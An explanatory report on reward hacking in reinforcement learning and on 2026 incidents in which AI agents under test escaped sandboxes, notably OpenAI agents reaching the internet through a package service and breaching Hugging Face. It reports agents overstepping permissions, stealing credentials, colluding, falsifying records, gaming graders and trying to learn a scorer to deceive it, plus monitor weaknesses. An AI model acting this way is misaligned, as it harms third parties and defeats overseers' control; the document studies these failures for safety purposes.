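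The basic rule behind such updates is called the policy gradient. In the notation of Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, slightly simplified, it is:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(q, o) · ∇ log πθ(o | q) ]

- θ stands for the model's weights.
- q is a question and o is an output, meaning one complete attempt.
- πθ(o | q) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces o when given q.
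- ∇ log πθ(o | q) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that output more likely.
- A(q, o) is the *advantage*, which is the output's reward minus the average reward for that question.
- E is an average over questions and over the outputs the model produces.
- J(θ) is the reward the model can expect on average, and ∇J(θ) is the direction in which to move the weights to increase it.

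The pipeline moves the weights a small step along the gradient, from θ to θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the learning rate. This makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

The grader's verdict enters the formula only through the A term. Suk and Duan define the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, but a real pipeline can only use what the grader reported. The formula does not represent how an output earned its reward.

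### One faulty success in eight attempts

A popular version of this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question and also divides by how much their rewards vary. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes the advantage of attempt i as

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is its reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the population standard deviation of the group's rewards.

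Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and fails each time. Seven attempts earn a 0, but a fault in the grader gives the eighth a 1.

- The average is μ = 1/8 = 0.125.
- The standard deviation is σ = √[(0.875² + 7 × 0.125²) / 8] ≈ 0.331.
- The faulty attempt's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65.
- Each other attempt's advantage is (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38.

The update makes the faulty attempt more likely and the other seven less likely, even if one of them was an honest attempt that nearly worked. If the eighth attempt had solved the task honestly, the rewards and every number above would have been the same. The version of GRPO that Suk and Duan analyse also divides by the length of the output, so each word of a short trick is reinforced more strongly than each word of a long honest solution.

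Rare successes get the largest advantages. If four of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1.00, and if seven succeed, each gets +0.38. This helps when a model has just discovered how to solve a hard problem, but it reinforces exploiting a newly discovered fault just as strongly.

If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights. The model therefore learns nothing from eight honest failures. On a task that is broken or too hard, the weights may change only when an attempt exploits the grader. Once all eight attempts exploit the grader, training stops reinforcing that behavior but doesn't reverse it.

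### Which faults a model learns

A single update changes a model only slightly, so a fault in the grader matters most when the model can trigger it again. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect graders and finds that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Random errors are fairly harmless. Suppose a grader accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, regardless of their other features. A wrong answer then gets an average reward of 0.2 and a right one 0.9. The gap has narrowed from 1 to 0.7, which slows learning, but right answers are still rewarded more, and no kind of wrong answer is rewarded more than another.

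A grader's errors are more dangerous when they depend on something the model can control. If a grader accepts every answer that contains a certain word, an answer with that word always earns 1, while an honest attempt earns less on average unless the model always succeeds. The table gives some of the results Gupta and Joshi collected. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the rows are not directly comparable.

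| Fault in the grader | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Reverses its verdicts on 40% of questions, chosen at random | 72.0% correct on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without the fault |
| Accepts answers that begin with "Certainly" | Success rate levels off at 64.3%, against 85.6% without the fault |
| Accepts answers that contain "python" | Success rate falls to 0.6%, against 85.6% without the fault |
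| Accepts stock phrases that introduce a solution | 94% of outputs become the phrase "Thought Process:" |
| Lets the model overwrite the evaluator | Cheating in 99.9% of attempts, with a true success rate of 1.2% |

The second and third rows come from controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who planted the faults themselves. They found that the damage depended on the extra reward for the trigger multiplied by how often the model produced the trigger before training. When a fault gave the extra reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The fourth row comes from work by Zhao, Liu and colleagues on judges that accept empty answers.

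The last row involves authority as well as measurement, because the model could change the program that scored it. Such access does not always lead to cheating. In another study in the review, only two of eight training runs learned to overwrite the tests when the models had no earlier training in how to do it. In the runs that did learn, cheating peaked at 80 or 90 per cent of attempts.

### Tampering with the reward process

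In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give a theory of why an agent might interfere with its own reward. They distinguish the *intended* reward, which matches what the designer wants, from the *observed* reward, which the agent receives. In their running example, an agent moves objects around a grid, gaining a point for each diamond in a goal area and losing one for each rock.

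The agent could improperly raise its observed reward in two ways. It could change the program that calculates the reward, for example so that rocks also earn points. Everitt and colleagues call this *reward function tampering*, which also includes interfering with the feedback people use to train or correct that program. The agent could instead change the information the program receives, so that it counts diamonds that aren't there. They call this *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for reward function).

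In Everitt and colleagues' terms, overwriting an evaluator is reward function tampering, and falsifying the test results it reads is RF-input tampering. A blank answer that a judge wrongly rewards is neither, because they exclude cases in which the agent merely exploits a badly designed reward. Their boundary is close to the last section's distinction between failures of authority and failures of measurement.

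In their theory, tampering is an *instrumental goal*, a means of obtaining reward, when the agent is able to tamper and doing so would increase its observed reward. Their diagrams show which events can influence which others. If no path leads from the agent's actions through the reward program to the reward, the agent has no reason to tamper, however capable it is. If there is such a path, the agent may have a reason, but the path alone doesn't establish that it does. Isolating a grader is meant to remove that path.

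The theory is about agents that choose actions to maximise reward, but the update in the worked example doesn't require the model to have that aim. An attempt that tampers by accident gets the same +2.65. Everitt and colleagues leave open how much understanding an agent would need, and note that competence often comes before comprehension.

### What OpenAI found in its own training runs

After the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved. In one task, an agent had to post to a practice social media site and make the post show a particular update time, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had full control over the machine. It used the browser to give itself the same control, then changed the time, and the attempt earned a positive reward.

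The agent had a right to use the site as a visitor would. The browser had permission to change anything on the machine, and nothing limited it to changes the agent was entitled to make. In the first step, the agent therefore used the browser's authority. After that, it used permissions of its own that nobody had meant to give it. The post ended up with the requested time, so a grader that checked only the result would have had no grounds to reject it. In the case of the copied software library in the last section, by contrast, the submission was not the work the task asked for.

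OpenAI also found that, over part of one training run, the agents increasingly probed their environment in ways outside the task. It says they mainly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network and system settings, and tested the limits of the tools provided. The run contributed to the model mainly responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI concludes that training reinforced the behaviour and that this "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

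The hedge is appropriate. A review of old transcripts can show that an agent did something and was rewarded for it, and it can reveal a trend if the same monitor reads all the transcripts from a run. But to find out whether the rewards caused the trend, OpenAI would have needed a second run in which the same behaviour was not rewarded. Probing was especially common when tools or internet access were missing or not working, so it could also have risen because the model was given more broken tasks, or because the model became better at navigating a computer.

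The monitor is another limitation. OpenAI had improved it using lessons from the incident, which should make it better at finding similar behaviour but not necessarily other kinds of cheating. Because of this change, the rates are not comparable with those from OpenAI's earlier monitoring. No one outside the company has confirmed the trend. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the incidents in training, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

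### Does learning to cheat lead to other misbehaviour?

The July incident raises the question of whether a model that learns to exploit graders will also behave badly elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the design of that test and reports an attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute.

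Anthropic's researchers took a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and taught it about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on invented articles that described them or by describing them in the prompt. Each method made a wrong program appear to pass its tests, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The researchers then trained the model on real coding tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training system, where these methods worked.

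The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to programming tests. It sometimes sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users, or pretended to share its developers' aims. Reading the invented articles alone had not produced this effect, which suggests that the rewarded cheating caused it.

Anthropic found that developers could limit the effect by preventing the cheating, making the model's safety training more varied, or using *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to see itself as breaking the rules. Inoculation prompting changes what the model learns from a reward but doesn't fix the grader.

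Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models from two families. When the prompt described the cheating methods and prohibited them, all four models still learned to use them. When the methods were described only in invented articles, the two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst models, a small Olmo, scored 12.8 per cent on the overall measure of misalignment, but most of that came from a single evaluation about framing a colleague, where 65 per cent of its responses were misaligned. On three other evaluations, the rate was between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent. A comparison model trained on tasks without the loopholes also became slightly more misaligned, which makes the effect of cheating less clear. The larger Olmo was significantly more misaligned than its own comparison model. In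 one version of the experiment, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned after learning to cheat.

Two of the four models also became more misaligned from the articles alone, which Anthropic's model did not. Inoculation prompting also had less clear results, and some of the highest rates of misbehaviour occurred with it. Golechha and colleagues did not have the details of Anthropic's training system and could not test models as large as the leading ones. They also suspect that their models only memorised three tricks, which might not affect the rest of the models' behaviour much. There is strong evidence that rewarded cheating becomes more common, but whether it makes a model worse in other ways seems to depend on the model and the training.

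Some training methods include a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In the experiment, models trained with a larger penalty more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs, so they do not consider the cause settled. Still, a monitor that relied on a model's stated reasoning would miss some of these cases. OpenAI's review also looked at actions and final outputs, which should help.

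### Do developers find and patch most of these faults?

OpenAI reports that it has patched the "vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed. If so, a steered reward might be an ordinary bug that training teams routinely fix. There is also evidence that some faults do little harm even when left unfixed.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on 250 programming tasks with two sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per task and accepted some wrong programs, while the larger set had about 105 per task. Zhang ran the training five times with each set, for 400 steps and with groups of eight attempts. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that about 48 per cent were actually wrong.

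The share of faulty rewards was about as high at the start of training as at the end, and it did not grow when Zhang doubled the length of training. On new tasks, the models trained with the weaker tests scored 0.20 points lower, and the analysis ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

These wrong programs received the same kind of advantage as in the worked example, so the arithmetic alone does not determine whether a fault spreads. They were ordinary mistakes that happened to pass a few weak tests, and all 55 in the largest group Zhang examined were different, so a model could not learn one trick from them and use it everywhere. By contrast, a word that a grader always accepts, or access to the evaluator, works on every task. Zhang's result is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it provides little evidence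 about faults that work on every task, or about larger models and longer training.

Developers can also find many faults before training. Zhang took 16 sample solutions to each task and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted well which tasks would later give faulty rewards. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) likewise proposes testing graders before training for "silent false positives", wrong answers that the grader accepts without warning. Guo and colleagues avoided some of the risk by not using learned models to grade reasoning tasks, because they had found such graders prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. They used model-based preference rewards only for general tasks, and only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

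OpenAI's figure covers only the hacks that the company observed, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its main training runs before July, but it identified the copied library as a new kind of cheating only when it investigated the intrusion. By then the pipeline had rewarded the behaviour. Patching the grader prevents further rewards but doesn't undo the earlier updates. The developer would have to return to an earlier version of the model or train the habit out of the current one.

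A grader that works at first can also fail as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without reference answers rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers, but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. Testing a grader once before training would not reveal this.

Besides patching individual faults, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders also reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping. In the worked example, such a grader could give 0 to the attempt that exploited the fault and 1 to an attempt that reported it, so the attempt that reported it would receive the +2.65. But the grader needs an accurate record of what the agent did, and some of the agents in July had tried to falsify their records.

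## What happened between OpenAI's models and Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody had told them to do this. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were looking for a way to pass it without solving its tasks. They reached the internet through a service that supplied them with software, and they got into Hugging Face through machines that process uploaded datasets.

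According to METR, about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards because the test was meant to measure how much the models could do.

### What the package service was for

Agents that write software often need packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no internet access, so OpenAI let agents install packages through its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that downloads packages from public sites and stores them. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from the internet if necessary.

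Artifactory could therefore send requests to the internet, while the sandboxed agents could not. OpenAI had given it this access only for downloading packages.

Agents that were supposed to work alone in their sandboxes also shared one copy of Artifactory, and many signed in with the same credential. According to METR, the product isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. A shared credential doesn't show which agent sent a request, so Artifactory had little basis for checking what a particular agent was allowed to do.

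### Early misuse and missed warnings

OpenAI says agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. It also describes a case on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task with links to online documents that it could not open. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but it wrote a file to the service in the process. Within days, agents with other broken tasks were using Artifactory to ask each other for missing files. They did not need to exploit a flaw to do this because the shared credential allowed it.

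On 26 May, agents got Artifactory to send requests to outside addresses. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent communicating through the service and found cases of forbidden internet access, but training continued. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 11 June OpenAI began training the persistent model, which could read what earlier models had left in Artifactory.

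On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory, and they could soon run their own commands on it. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

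The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy use of Artifactory crashed it late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained administrator rights. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. When they brought up a new copy on 6 July, they blocked the flawed function, stopped giving new jobs the shared credential and limited the kinds of request agents could make. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog. The response leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating or why it mattered, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

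This response dealt with the software flaw and the overly broad credential. But the new copy of Artifactory still had internet access, and agents could still send it requests. OpenAI's records show three failed attempts on 6 July to make it contact outside addresses. An attempt just after midnight on 8 July succeeded, less than two days after the rebuild.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents also found a new way to communicate on 8 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR counts about 1,200 that exchanged messages or files over the next few days. About 700 of these later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

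On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. The second then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so it went through Artifactory instead. That day, agents also took over a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. They used it as their base for attacks outside OpenAI. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

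On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. OpenAI counts 14, all with permission to upload. METR says the agent found two that worked, and neither organization explains the difference.

Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's workers, the machines that process datasets, to return the contents of its own files, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. About 11 and a half hours later, another malicious dataset ran a command on a worker. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

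OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, private network and internal messaging. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It found no access to customer content beyond five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym.

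On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to change one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and propose the change as a draft pull request. The repository's automated build then ran their code, which contacted an outside address. The change never became part of a release.

The attack was already slowing down when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process ended them, but does not know why.

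### Detection and containment

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company could tell that autonomous agents were responsible, but not which model they used or who was running them. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Less than three hours after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. They also used a recently published Linux flaw to take control of the machine running Artifactory, and gained administrator rights over a cluster of machines. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI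 says this activity was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two because of its own breach. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had cut off the agents a week earlier without knowing whose they were.

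That day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off most of the sandboxes' network access and removed Artifactory from them. It announced its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the persistent model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed from the same family.

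### Which steps used a confused deputy?

The table sorts the main steps into the four categories used for the converter example, of which only borrowed authority involves a confused deputy.

| Step | Category | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used the shared credential to leave files and messages in Artifactory | Excess permission | A narrower credential for each agent |
| Artifactory sent requests to outside addresses for agents | Borrowed authority | A check on which addresses the agents were entitled to reach |
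| A flaw gave agents administrator rights over Artifactory | Plain software exploit | Correct code |
| Agents signed in to Hugging Face as other users | Stolen or exposed credentials | Protection of the users' credentials |
| A dataset worker returned its own secrets to an uploader | Borrowed authority | A check on which files the uploader was entitled to read |
| A dataset ran commands on a worker | Plain software exploit | Code that treated the dataset's settings only as data |

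The requests through Artifactory were server-side request forgery. The agents chose the address, and Artifactory made the request using its own network access. The agents did not need to take control of Artifactory, because it was designed to fetch content from the internet.

This step also involved bugs, so one could reasonably call it a software exploit. OpenAI describes the July route as a previously unknown vulnerability, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws in Artifactory. But fixing the first flaws did not stop the agents for long, because they could still use the service's internet access.

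On 9 July, an agent with full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox still could not get past OpenAI's network controls by itself. It got out only by using a service that the controls trusted.

The first dataset attack on Hugging Face closely resembles the case of the converter that could read its own settings. The worker was allowed to read its own files, and an uploader was allowed to have a dataset processed. Nothing prevented the uploader from combining the two and receiving the worker's secrets as if they were data. The second attack is more like the case of the faulty Qwen3-Coder parser, because the worker ran text that it should have treated as data. Correcting that mistake would have stopped the harm without changing what uploaders were allowed to do.

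Most of what followed inside Hugging Face relied on stolen credentials. Once the agents had the worker's secrets, other systems accepted them as legitimate, so the agents did not need to exploit another deputy.

Two of the six steps were therefore confused deputy failures, and they took the agents out of OpenAI's sandboxes and gave them their first access to Hugging Face's internal systems. The agents needed the exposed user credentials because, as far as OpenAI has observed, their attempts to create accounts failed. A person could presumably have opened an account and uploaded the same dataset without them.

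OpenAI also describes a step on 9 July that could have created another confused deputy. Agents exploited a flaw to make Artifactory store their own software under the name of a trusted CyberGym component. A test machine that requested the component would have run the agents' code as part of the test, but OpenAI found no sign that any machine did.

### Why the agents kept going

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

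Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. METR cites an estimate by the test's designers that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's models having answered 78 per cent of the tasks at least once. The estimate may be too high, or the models may have found some answers through shortcuts, since OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag.

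OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the others when they had a larger reasoning budget. Its models rarely gave up on a task, and over time they tried methods further outside the rules. Under the instructions, agents could use only the specified vulnerability and would fail if they used another approach. An agent with an impossible task therefore had no permitted way to succeed.

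Contact with other agents made this worse. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but thought it would help the group. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to act against Hugging Face. Another agent told it to go ahead, and it took this as authorisation, although the second agent had no right to attack Hugging Face either. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

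### What were the agents looking for?

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation when it announced its involvement on 21 July. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had mostly been trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

By the time of the attack, the agents didn't need the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped to find records on Hugging Face showing how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

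Hugging Face worked mainly from its own records and from logs it recovered from the agents' base on Modal, so it had to infer the agents' motive from their actions. METR and Redwood could also read the agents' reasoning. The five datasets fit either explanation, since material about the tests could contain solutions as well as clues about scoring. METR's account is more convincing because it also explains why agents that already had correct flags continued the attack.

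OpenAI's August publications don't fully settle on one explanation for the agents' behaviour. Its technical report says that the agents were looking for solutions online. Its shorter summary calls this a main reason, but also says that many agents continued because of the check they imagined. Motives may have differed between agents. METR warns that it relied heavily on AI to analyse transcripts too long for people to read in full.

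The companies' reports have also changed. Hugging Face first reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and later specified the five customer datasets. In July, OpenAI added details about its models' use of accounts on four other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of public reporting as long as the companies date their corrections instead of silently changing their claims.

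Hugging Face's account also makes the agents seem less aggressive than the number of stolen credentials might suggest. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious as it worked out what it could do. This is compatible with METR's finding that the agents knew they were outside their task, since they could be careful about damage while ignoring the limits on their access.

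### Would the usual safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity, including filters that detect dangerous hacking requests and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran the reviewing model on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In another experiment, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold.

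METR did not assess the safeguards, but thinks the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI had turned those filters off on purpose. A test can't measure how well a model hacks if a filter stops the model from hacking, so this kind of evaluation has to rely more on the sandbox and the services around it.

The hundredfold reduction is impressive but might not have been enough. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained, and individual agents discovered several of the most important steps before sharing them. But seven agents would have had far less help. OpenAI also calls these experiments preliminary.

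OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since OpenAI used this incident to improve the system, but an earlier alert doesn't guarantee an earlier response. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, responders connected suspicious activity to the right evaluation but let it continue. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

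### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It accepts that both its security and its models' training were at fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the company still regards the problem as "mostly prosaic". He also criticises OpenAI's technical report for including almost none of the models' reasoning and nothing about why employees decided not to intervene.

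OpenAI's own timeline gives some support to this criticism. Agents had been misusing Artifactory in ordinary training since the spring, although the July attack may have required an unusual combination of conditions. Broken tasks were enough to start the misuse, and OpenAI says it cannot easily remove every broken task from training on that scale. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises the signs that staff saw and did not act on.

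Other critics focus on the independent investigation. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that three researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the analysis, and they could not test the persistent model. OpenAI also chose the investigators and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first misuse in the spring, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and the company's response.

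METR acknowledges most of these limits. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the findings, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did and why, but it cannot show whether OpenAI's training or its security was more to blame.

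OpenAI did not release the exact prompt it gave the agents in the test, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR's description of the instructions partly makes up for this. It suggests that the agents were not simply following a badly worded request, because they discussed the rule against other methods at length and looked for ways around it.

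A different view is that AI was not the main problem. The title of trackr.live's account calls the breach a flaw in a dataset pipeline "wearing an AI costume". There is a good case for this view, since services that process strangers' files have had such flaws for years, and Hugging Face had already removed dataset scripts from its software library because of a similar risk. The pipeline's workers would have revealed the same secrets to a human attacker, and a check on what uploaders could read would have worked against human and AI attackers alike.

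This explains how the agents got into Hugging Face, but not how they reached the internet or why they were attacking anyone. It also understates their persistence. When OpenAI repaired Artifactory in early July, the agents found another way through it within two days, and they might have found another way into Hugging Face if its workers had been secure. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

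Legal responsibility also remains unresolved. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a lab, and asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its computer crime law. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

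## Which other incidents with models under test fit the pattern?

The July intrusion combined two confused deputy failures with software flaws, stolen credentials and overly broad permissions. Most other public cases were simpler and involved no deputy, because the models already had the internet access they needed. The clearest exception dates from 2024.

### A container service in 2024

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a safety report from September 2024, describes a security exercise in which a version of o1-preview without its final safety training had to attack a program and retrieve a flag. The program was supposed to run in a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, but a bug stopped the container from starting. The model searched the network for the container and found the service that managed containers on the host, the machine that ran the evaluation. Because of a misconfiguration,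 this service accepted the model's requests. The model briefly tried to find out why the challenge had failed, then got the service to start an altered copy of the container that revealed the flag.

The service had permission to start and change containers on the host, while the model was permitted only to attack the challenge from outside. The service worked as designed, but nothing checked who could send it requests. This was borrowed authority, because the model had no permission of its own to start a container and needed the service to do it. One could also call it excess permission, since anyone who can reach such a service effectively controls it.

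OpenAI calls the behaviour "benign" and says its infrastructure remained secure because it did not rely on the boundary the model had crossed. This does not address the test result, which a grader that checked only for the flag would have accepted. In its December report on the full o1 model, OpenAI (2024) said it had not seen this kind of reward hacking again on its cybersecurity tasks, but the same opportunity may not have come up.

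### Tests with accidental internet access

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google broke into real organisations during exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, but misconfigurations left some of the exercises connected to the internet. The testers had told Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that they had no internet access.

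Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in July, and Anthropic added a fourth in a September assessment. In one of these incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records.

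In another incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise. It may have stopped by chance, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that case as closely.

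OpenAI (2026) described a similar confusion over names, in which its model exploited a basic flaw in a real website, then found and used credentials for it. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed a password in one run and found exposed logins in public code repositories in two others. Google says the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies.

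In all these cases, the models first used a network connection that nobody had meant to give them, which is excess permission. They then got into the real systems through ordinary software flaws and weak or exposed passwords, without needing another service to make requests for them. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended.

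### The security company's scanner

The remaining Anthropic incident did involve a deputy. During its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed and ran it.

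One of these was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The model's code ran on the scanner and took the company's credentials, which the model then used to get into a database.

The model published the package using internet access it was not meant to have, which is a case of excess permission. The scanner then acted as a deputy by running a stranger's code with the scanner's own permissions, much as a build runner does. Running that code was part of its normal work, so fixing bugs would not have prevented the harm. Getting into the database relied on stolen credentials. Anthropic thinks the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, even though its purpose was to look for malware.

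The model had no information that the security company existed. Hardy's customer had to learn the name of the billing file, whereas this deputy acted for a model that had never chosen to use it. A service can therefore use its authority on behalf of a model whose attack is aimed at something else.

In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on operational failures, because the models had described the systems they attacked as simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the transcripts to make the danger clearer, Mythos 5 stopped only if the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that the attack was unauthorised.

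This revision affects how far a developer can rely on telling a model what is off limits, but it doesn't change the verdicts, which depend on whose permissions the models used rather than on what the models believed. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. This is much the same weakness as that of a model judge that accepts a bad answer. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block actions, catch such behaviour reliably.

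### The UK institute's open test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, having switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

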